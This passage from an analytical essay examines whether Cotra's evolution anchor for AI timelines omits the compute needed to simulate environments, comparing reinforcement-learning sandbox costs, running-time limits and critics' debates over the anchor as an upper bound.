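The environment only has to deliver a few bytes from a disk. If that takes 1,000 operations, the environment ratio is about 3 × 10^-10. Developers also filter their text, sometimes with a small network. A filter with 100 million parameters would take 2 × 10^8 FLOP per token and raise the ratio to about 6 × 10^-5, so Cotra was right to treat text as needing almost no compute to serve.

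Like other recordings, text cannot show whether a model's untried repair to a program works, so somebody has to run the program to find out.

### The largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a later *New York Times* count of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By Cotra's figures, all animal brains together perform that much computation in under two minutes.

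The evolution anchor is 14 orders of magnitude larger. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, closing the gap would take another 20 years.

Some leading models need less compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discusses Anthropic's statement that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the company's largest models could have used more, since the statement only covers "most" of them.

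### Environments that have to run

For reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system where it can run commands without damaging anything else. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build these training environments, and describe a task as a prompt plus a grader, usually a program that scores the result. A task might be to repair a software project until its tests pass, or to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt needs its own sandbox.

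Unlike any simulator of nature, a coding sandbox leaves little room for a reality gap, because the model works on real software that a computer can run exactly. Even so, when Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded 500 repairs already known to be correct in *Sandman*, 15 of them passed or failed depending on settings such as network access. Copies of websites are less reliable, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many are too buggy to be useful.

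Yan and colleagues also give the most detailed account of what sandboxes cost. In two weeks of October 2026, Amazon created 3.13 million of them for 122 training runs on coding tasks. Each typically reserved two virtual processor cores and 8 gibibytes of memory. In three of the four groups of runs, the sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs.

Most of that money paid for idle machines. In the runs Yan and colleagues traced, sandboxes were idle for 74% to 91% of their lifetimes, waiting for the model's next action. A separate sample used about a tenth of its reserved processor time.

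These figures allow a rough estimate in FLOP. There were about 3.5 sandbox-hours per GPU-hour, which is equivalent to seven reserved cores per GPU, of which about 0.7 would be busy. The environment ratio is then about 7 × 10^-6. This assumes that a busy core performs 10^9 useful operations per second, as in the estimate for Dota, and that a GPU averages 10^14 FLOP/s, around a twentieth of its maximum. If every busy core ran at its maximum, the ratio would still be only about 4 × 10^-4.

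The ratios are much higher when measured by time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that coding agents spent 40% to 45% of each task on the model's reasoning and 13% to 24% on running tools. Starting the sandbox and the agent took the rest. In *AutoForge* (2025), which trained agents to serve simulated customers, the language models took six times as long as the environment. The environment spent nearly all of its time waiting for another language model, which played the customer.

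Breakdowns can sharply increase the environment's share of the time. *RollArt* (2025) found that setting up environments normally took 15% of a training step, but when environments timed out, resetting them took 78% of the time spent generating attempts. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that sandboxes with stronger isolation spend more time starting up. A stalled sandbox can keep an expensive GPU waiting while doing almost no computation itself.

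### A worked example: repairing a compiled program

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program that takes two minutes to compile and two minutes to test on two cores. The agent compiles and tests the program three times and the grader does so once, which takes 16 minutes in total. The model processes 60,000 tokens, of which it writes 30,000 at 50 a second. It uses 22 billion parameters for each token, like one of the models trained on coding tasks in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026).

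Running the model takes 2 × 2.2 × 10^10 × 60,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP, and updating it takes three times as much again. The sandbox uses 1,920 core-seconds, or about 2 × 10^12 operations. At the prices that Yan and colleagues used, a GPU costs about $20 an hour and a sandbox 10 to 20 cents. The comparison comes out as follows:

| Measure | Model | Sandbox | Sandbox ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.6 |
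| Money | 59 cents | 4 to 9 cents | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| FLOP | 1.1 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^-4 |

The durations are invented, but the pattern matches the published measurements. The sandbox can take longer than the model and still do a tiny fraction of the arithmetic, because a compiler runs on two ordinary CPU cores while the model multiplies billions of numbers for every token.

Designing a task costs far more than running its sandbox. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a model attempts each task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that is $480, or $2,400 if developers use the task five times. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in arguing that developers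 should pay for good ones. But if its estimate is roughly right, designing a task can cost nearly as much as running the model on it.

### Why the ratio could rise

Longer tasks may include more building and testing. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the number of tool calls per attempt rose from 20 to 51 as training progressed. Yan and colleagues found that tests took 8% to 11% of the time in a training step when each attempt faced one set of tests, and 38% when it faced two. But longer tasks also produce longer transcripts, which Mechanize says are growing fivefold a year. Longer tasks therefore raise the environment ratio only if the tools' work grows faster than the model's.

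Faster GPUs raise the ratio of environment time to model time, but not the ratio of environment FLOP to model FLOP. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) measured a system that answered questions by searching documents on a CPU. The search took 81% to 83% of the total time with a slower GPU and up to 89% with a faster one.

Real experiments could change the FLOP ratio itself. METR (2026), which tests AI agents, studied how well these agents improve the training of other models. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The Decoder reports that six models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions to a version that people had already optimised heavily.

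A speedrun attempt now takes about a minute and a half, so it uses up to 7 × 10^17 FLOP, about 270 times what the model in the worked example needs to process 60,000 tokens. Even a model using a trillion parameters per token would need about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP to process that many. If an agent ran one such experiment for every 60,000 tokens, the environment would therefore use more compute than the model. Experiments on larger models would need far more compute.

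### Why the ratio could fall

A compiler, like a physics engine, does the same work regardless of the model's size. If the model in the worked example used a trillion parameters per token instead of 22 billion, the FLOP ratio would fall from 2 × 10^-4 to about 4 × 10^-6.

More reasoning before each action has the same effect. *Exstill* (2026) examined eight customer-service episodes in which reasoning made up 86% of the tokens the agent wrote. The other 14% went to the tools or the customer. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generating attempts took 84% of training time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when responses could run to 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 or more, the share exceeded 95%. These figures don't separate out the sandboxes, but longer reasoning doesn't make the tests take longer to run.

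Sandboxes could also become cheaper, since they mostly sit idle. Some training needs little processor time. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes a run of about 46 hours with 280 sandboxes at a time, each with one virtual core. At Amazon's list price, that much processor time costs about $640.

In ordinary software work, the tools will probably keep using far fewer FLOP than the model, because closing the gap would require the model to shrink, or the tools' compute to grow, by several orders of magnitude. AI research is the most likely exception.

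### What these models can do

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests work on real software projects, and 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at the command line. Anthropic has since released stronger models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

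Progress has also sped up since developers began relying more on reinforcement learning. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without such reasoning gained six points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, reasoning and the compute used to run models all increased at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. One of the four measures in that analysis showed no acceleration. It was based on a test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. This fits the idea that models improve most at the kinds of work they are trained on.

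Developers have built systems that do skilled intellectual work without simulating a habitat, a body or a population of competitors. Developers who have access to human records do not need an evolutionary environment to produce these abilities.

### Borrowing from human minds

A critic can object that language models got their intelligence from people, whose brains evolved in a world that would take far more compute to simulate than a text environment. Text contains explanations, plans, proofs and corrected mistakes, so a model that learns to predict it is learning from the results of human thought.

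If a writer produces one token a second and a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the writer's brain does about 300 times as much computation per token as PaLM's training did. Writing PaLM's 780 billion training tokens would then have taken about 8 × 10^26 FLOP of human brain activity, close to the total for GPT-6 Astra. This estimate excludes the writers' education and the evolution that produced their brains.

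Reinforcement learning is a partial answer, because the model learns from the results of its own actions. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes a shift from fixed datasets to environments as the source of the training signal. A model can find a repair that no programmer wrote, and running the tests confirms that it works.

But this kind of learning needs some successes to start from, because the training program has nothing to reinforce if every attempt at a task fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A network that had never seen human text would choose tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token command would be 1 in 10^50. Pretraining makes the first successes likely enough to learn from.

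Developers could begin with much easier tasks and reward intermediate steps, as Lenski and colleagues did in Avida. People would then have to supply those steps, in addition to the programming languages, software projects and tests they already supply. To answer the objection, a network would have to start from random parameters, without human recordings, and develop general abilities in a world that takes little compute to simulate. The networks that played Dota and hide-and-seek started that way, but they learned only skills suited to those games.

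## Whether the evolution anchor is an upper bound

Models trained on text now do skilled intellectual work, and they have used about 14 orders of magnitude less compute than the evolution anchor. Whether this confirms that the anchor is an upper bound depends on which of three claims "upper bound" refers to.

| Name | Claim | Effect of leaving out the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Brain count | All animal brains together have performed about 10^41 FLOP | None |
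| Rerun claim | Spending 10^41 FLOP on a rerun of evolution would produce human-level intelligence | Could make it false |
| General bound | Some method can produce human-level AI for 10^41 FLOP or less | Removes one argument for it |

People usually argue from the brain count to the rerun claim, and from there to the general bound. An expensive environment breaks the first inference, because a developer who budgets only for brains would run out of compute. It does not refute the general bound, because developers can choose whichever method needs the least:

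compute needed = the smaller of (cost of a rerun, cost of the cheapest other method)

Suppose rerunning evolution takes 10^51 FLOP because of the compute needed to simulate the environment, while some form of training on human text takes 10^30. The compute needed is then 10^30 FLOP, so the evolution anchor of 10^41 is a true upper bound, but for reasons unrelated to evolution.

The general bound now appears to hold. Ahuja and Schmidt made a similar observation in 2023 about GPT-4, whose training took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Cotra's average ancestral population performs that much computation in two seconds, so anyone who took the anchor literally would have expected GPT-4 to achieve about what the world's nematodes do in that time. The anchor may be far too high and still be a valid upper bound. But anyone who thinks text-trained models will stop improving before they reach human ability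 can't use those models' success to support the bound, and must rely on the rerun claim instead.

### Bounding instead of pinpointing

The best-known defence of using the anchor this way is Holden Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method. He expects narrow systems to attract money and data and gradually become broader, rather than anyone building transformative AI through one enormous run of blind trial and error. But he thinks the report is useful because it shows which dates would be surprising.

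He dates the evolution anchor to 2100. Cotra projects that by then developers could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed, which he describes as enough to re-create the progress natural selection made. He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at two in three, and says he would have trouble understanding an estimate below one in three. He also gives even odds of transformative AI by 2060, but that estimate depends on smaller training runs, for models up to ten times the size of a human brain.

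Karnofsky claims that the compute would be enough to rerun evolution, and this claim is weaker if simulating the environment takes a lot of compute. That doesn't affect his other reason for choosing 2100, which is that 80 years is longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote. He also concedes that, besides having enough compute, developers would have to arrange for an AI to get a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter, and that this may be prohibitively difficult. However, he treats this as a problem of design and labour and adds no compute for it.

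Cotra expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that transformative AI would need substantially more computation than all animal brains have performed. She disagreed, but thought the evolution hypothesis should give that possibility substantial weight. Her distribution for the anchor therefore extends well above 10^41, and she separately reserved a 10% probability for requirements above every anchor.

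### Whether a few orders of magnitude matter

When Sempere pointed out in 2022 that the evolution anchor omits the environment, he asked readers to adjust their views only slightly. He suggested widening their forecasts a little toward later dates and putting slightly less trust in Karnofsky's argument that this may be the most important century in history. He put the shift at about 0.1% for someone who keeps a careful forecast and cares little about the evolution anchor, and perhaps 10% for someone who moves all of Cotra's weight on that anchor to much later dates. The omission mattered to him because he believed a literal rerun of evolution would probably work, which made the anchor persuasive to him when finer-grained arguments were not.

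Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who had proposed a graphics card for every 10-metre square of the planet, replied that even six more orders of magnitude would hardly change his view. He used the anchor as a loose upper bound on a distribution, and expected developers to succeed long before they had that much compute.

Another commenter objected to the order of these arguments. Sempere had addressed people who rely on the bound. Kokotajlo had first defended the bound by arguing that simulating an environment would not take too much compute, then called the bound unimportant when that defence ran into difficulties. The commenter compared this to publishing a forecast of 1,000 years and telling a critic who prefers ten that the spreadsheet lets users enter their own number. The commenter also gave the anchor very little weight. Kokotajlo partly conceded, saying he hadn't realised that some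 people placed a lot of probability near 10^41 and that, for them, the environment might push the date back by decades or even centuries.

How long the delay would be depends on how fast compute grows. The table compares the recent fivefold yearly growth in training compute with the slower pace that Shulman and Bostrom quoted, one order of magnitude every 6.7 years:

| Environment ratio | Delay at fivefold growth a year | Delay at the slower pace |
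|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 years | 7 years |
| 10^6 | 9 years | 40 years |
| 10^10 | 14 years | 67 years |
| 10^38 (every atom) | 54 years | 255 years |

Fivefold growth requires budgets to keep rising, which can't last for decades, so the slower column is the better guide for a date as distant as 2100. At the slower rate, a ratio of a million would matter a great deal to anyone whose case for AI this century depended on the anchor. Kokotajlo was right that few careful forecasters were in that position. But the bound was most useful for persuading sceptics who distrusted every route to AI that needed less compute, and they are the people for whom leaving out the environment matters.

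### Efficiency gains that may not carry over

Forecasts of this kind also assume that better algorithms will keep reducing the compute a task requires. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the training compute needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that the reduction for leading AI models since 2020 has been closer to threefold a year.

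These are measurements of neural networks, and one participant in the 2022 discussion doubted that anything similar would happen to simulators. Suppose the brains in a rerun become three times cheaper every year while the environment doesn't improve at all. Start with Kokotajlo's budget, which allows 4 × 10^40 FLOP for the environment:

| | Brain term (FLOP) | Environment term (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Environment ratio |
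|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^41 | 4 × 10^40 | 1.4 × 10^41 | 0.4 |
| After ten years | 1.7 × 10^36 | 4 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^40 | 24,000 |

Ten years of progress make the brains nearly 60,000 times cheaper and the whole project only 3.5 times cheaper.

The example is deliberately harsh. Some algorithmic gains let a network learn from fewer trials, which would reduce both terms by cutting the number of simulated seconds. Only the gains that reduce the compute needed for each second of thinking leave the environment term unchanged, and the published rates mix the two kinds. Simulators also improve, as the hide-and-seek game did when it was rebuilt, though the rebuild saved time more clearly than it saved FLOP. Cotra's spreadsheet lets users set a separate rate of progress for each anchor, as Kokotajlo pointed out, but a single rate for the evolution anchor can't represent two terms that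 fall at different speeds.

A FLOP count also leaves out some of the engineering needed to simulate a planet, such as the work of keeping chips equally busy as they get faster and as programmers divide the computation among more of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how much work this takes for LLMs. A company that succeeds at it will measure no algorithmic progress from that work.

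### Running time

Even with enough compute to rerun evolution, a developer could find that the run takes longer than a lifetime. Each moment in a simulated world depends on the one before, so adding chips can make the world larger or more detailed, but later years still can't be calculated before earlier ones. Klocke and colleagues' 1.25-kilometre Earth model runs 146 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating 10^16 seconds would take about two million years.

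A program built for speed could do better, but not by enough. If it updates the world 100 times per simulated second, it has to complete 10^18 updates in sequence. Exchanging data between chips in a fast supercomputer takes roughly a microsecond, so at one exchange per update:

10^18 updates × 10^-6 seconds = 10^12 seconds ≈ 32,000 years

For the simulation to finish in ten years, each update would have to take about 0.3 nanoseconds, less time than light takes to travel ten centimetres. A 30-year run in which each update took a microsecond would cover about 300,000 simulated years, roughly a thousandth of the span the anchor is based on.

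Kokotajlo answered an earlier version of this worry by saying that the anchor is a thought experiment in which only the result of the computation matters. That is a fair defence of the rerun claim as a statement about FLOP. It doesn't help a forecast, as his critics noted, because a forecaster who converts FLOP into dates assumes that people can use the compute once they have it. Kokotajlo accepted that communication delays could make the run last at least dozens of years, but thought this didn't matter for decisions because the date was already so remote.

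Faster generations and longer time steps would shorten the run, but splitting it into many separate runs would help much less. Ahuja and Schmidt quote the AI researcher John Schulman, who considers many independent computations far less useful than one that runs proportionally longer. Evolution builds each adaptation on earlier ones, so a thousand worlds that each run for 600,000 years would mostly repeat the same early stages.

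### The space of possible brains

Even with a suitable world and enough time, evolution can find only the kinds of brain that its genomes can describe. This is Jennifer Lin's main objection to the anchor in *Biological Anchors External Review* (April 2022). Lin argues that nobody knows how to specify a space of designs that contains something capable of general intelligence and that a program could search efficiently. If so, multiplying the number of worms by the seconds of evolution can't establish an upper bound, because it counts the computation in a search without specifying the designs to search.

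According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Lin thinks evolution explored a much larger space of designs than AI researchers had covered in 2020. Signals in brains travel both forwards and backwards through complicated wiring. The rules for how a brain's state changes from moment to moment seem more elaborate than those in artificial networks, and the wiring itself can change during an animal's life. She suggests defining a space wide enough to include animal brains, then estimating how much compute various search methods would need to find a human-like one. Trying every design would give an upper limit too high to be useful, because just 200 yes-or-no choices allow about 10^60 designs, and 10^41 FLOP wouldn't be enough to look at each of them once.

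She is less worried about simulating the environment and the bodies, given the state of virtual reality. Her confidence seems right for how a landscape looks, but too optimistic for soil, parasites and the other organisms that make up most of an animal's surroundings.

One forum reader replied, much as Shulman and Bostrom had argued, that engineers wouldn't copy nature. They would instead let abstract digital entities evolve, which should be "wildly faster". This is plausible as a claim about speed but less convincing as a defence of the bound, because the brain count is based on a search that succeeded in nature, while abstract worlds such as Tierra and Avida have so far produced nothing close to general intelligence.

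Another reader thought the disagreement was about how likely it is that brains contain some essential design that current algorithms can't reach. The reader put Lin's figure at 50%, Cotra's at 10% and their own at no more than 5%, and Lin agreed with this description. She added that this one guess could affect a forecast more than everything else in the report. Progress since then counts against her doubts about current algorithms, since networks of a familiar kind have acquired many of the abilities in question. It has little bearing on her objection to rerunning evolution, because people designed those networks and supplied their training text.

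*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* combines these worries. It broadly accepts that enough compute would eventually let evolution find general intelligence, but predicts that a first attempt would produce almost nothing. Either life wouldn't start, or the creatures wouldn't get far beyond the abilities their designers built in. Novelty stalled in Tierra and later artificial worlds, which fits this prediction fairly well. Developers could respond to such a failure by simulating the physics in more detail or by searching through many different worlds, but either would take more compute. The essay also warns that a shortcut may save compute by closing off a direction in which evolution needed to search.

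### Savings and luck

Some corrections lower the estimate. Cotra pointed out that fitness in nature is a noisy signal, since a clever animal can die in a flood and a dull one can have many offspring. Artificial tests could reward the desired behaviour much more directly. Kokotajlo guessed that such improvements would reduce the compute needed by about six orders of magnitude, near the low end of what Shulman and Bostrom had allowed for. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, cut the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are less efficient than the methods developers already use.

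The anchor could be too low if evolution on Earth was lucky. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here is weak evidence that a second attempt would succeed. Erdil estimated that allowing for this adds at most six orders of magnitude to the anchor. The estimate relies on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which life has to pass about six "hard steps", each unlikely in the time available, and roughly one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands through space.

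Six orders of magnitude may seem too few for odds of 10^20 to one. But in models of this kind, the chance of passing every step grows as the running time raised to the power of the number of steps. To make success likely, a run would have to be longer by a factor of about:

(10^20)^(1/6) ≈ 2,000 with six steps

(10^20)^(1/3) ≈ 5 million with three steps, the low end of Hanson's range

The second figure is close to Erdil's ceiling. Either would make the running-time problem much worse, and replacing one long run with separate short ones would lose the advantage.

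Erdil also gives a reason to make no correction. The abilities that distinguish human intelligence seem to have evolved within the last ten million years, whereas evenly spaced hard steps would put the latest one about 300 million years ago. On that view, the move from apes to humans was not a hard step. This supports making no correction for a simulation that starts with apes, but the evolution anchor starts 600 million years ago, so a rerun from there would still have to pass at least one hard step.

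If a designer could cut the compute by six orders of magnitude and the correction for luck raised it by six, the estimate would stay at 10^41. The evidence for the designer's reduction is stronger, because the Avida experiments showed directly that better-arranged rewards help, while the luck correction depends on a model of alien civilisations that nobody can check. However, no experiment shows how much a designer could reduce the compute needed to reach general intelligence, so only the direction of that effect is well supported.

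### Retrospectives

Later reviews of Cotra's forecast have mostly focused on issues other than the evolution anchor. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander attributes the forecast's error to its growth rates. Cotra's figures implied that the compute available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. In 2025 John Crox put the measured rates into an updated version of the model that Tom Davidson had published in 2023, and got a median date of 2030 for human-level AI. The correction did not involve the environment or the number of worms. Alexander misstates the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but the error does not affect his argument.

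Alexander also revisits an early criticism by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who complained that the report's forecast mostly restated an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, since even a simulation of all evolution becomes affordable if that trend lasts long enough. The criticism fits the evolution anchor well, because the anchor implies a date only if hardware keeps getting cheaper until somebody can pay for the simulation. Alexander thinks the assumption turned out not to matter, because AI seems likely to reach human level before the hardware trend ends.

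*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to that retrospective, is much more critical. Nematodes account for more than 90% of the computation in the anchor, and the essay argues that what individual worms computed has no bearing on how humans evolved. It treats the anchor's inclusion as a sign that the method of generating estimates had lost touch with reality, and does not accept that the highest and lowest anchors cancelling out makes up for this. The objection is fair if the anchor is used as a best guess, but weaker if it is used as an upper bound, because unnecessary worms only loosen the bound. Removing them would also remove most of the brain term, so the environment would account for a larger share of the total.

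According to Ahuja and Schmidt, a survey published in March 2023 found that Cotra's report was the second most common source people deferred to when forming their views on AI timelines. The two already thought it less informative than it had been two years earlier, because forecasters could extrapolate from existing AI systems. The evolution anchor has since become background reading. *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes it in an optional appendix. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* reports that Kokotajlo praised Cotra's general model, but that *AI 2027*, the scenario he later helped write, replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the compute required. Alexander's account of the current debate gives more attention to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which researchers can measure without estimating the compute needed to simulate a worm's brain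 or its environment.
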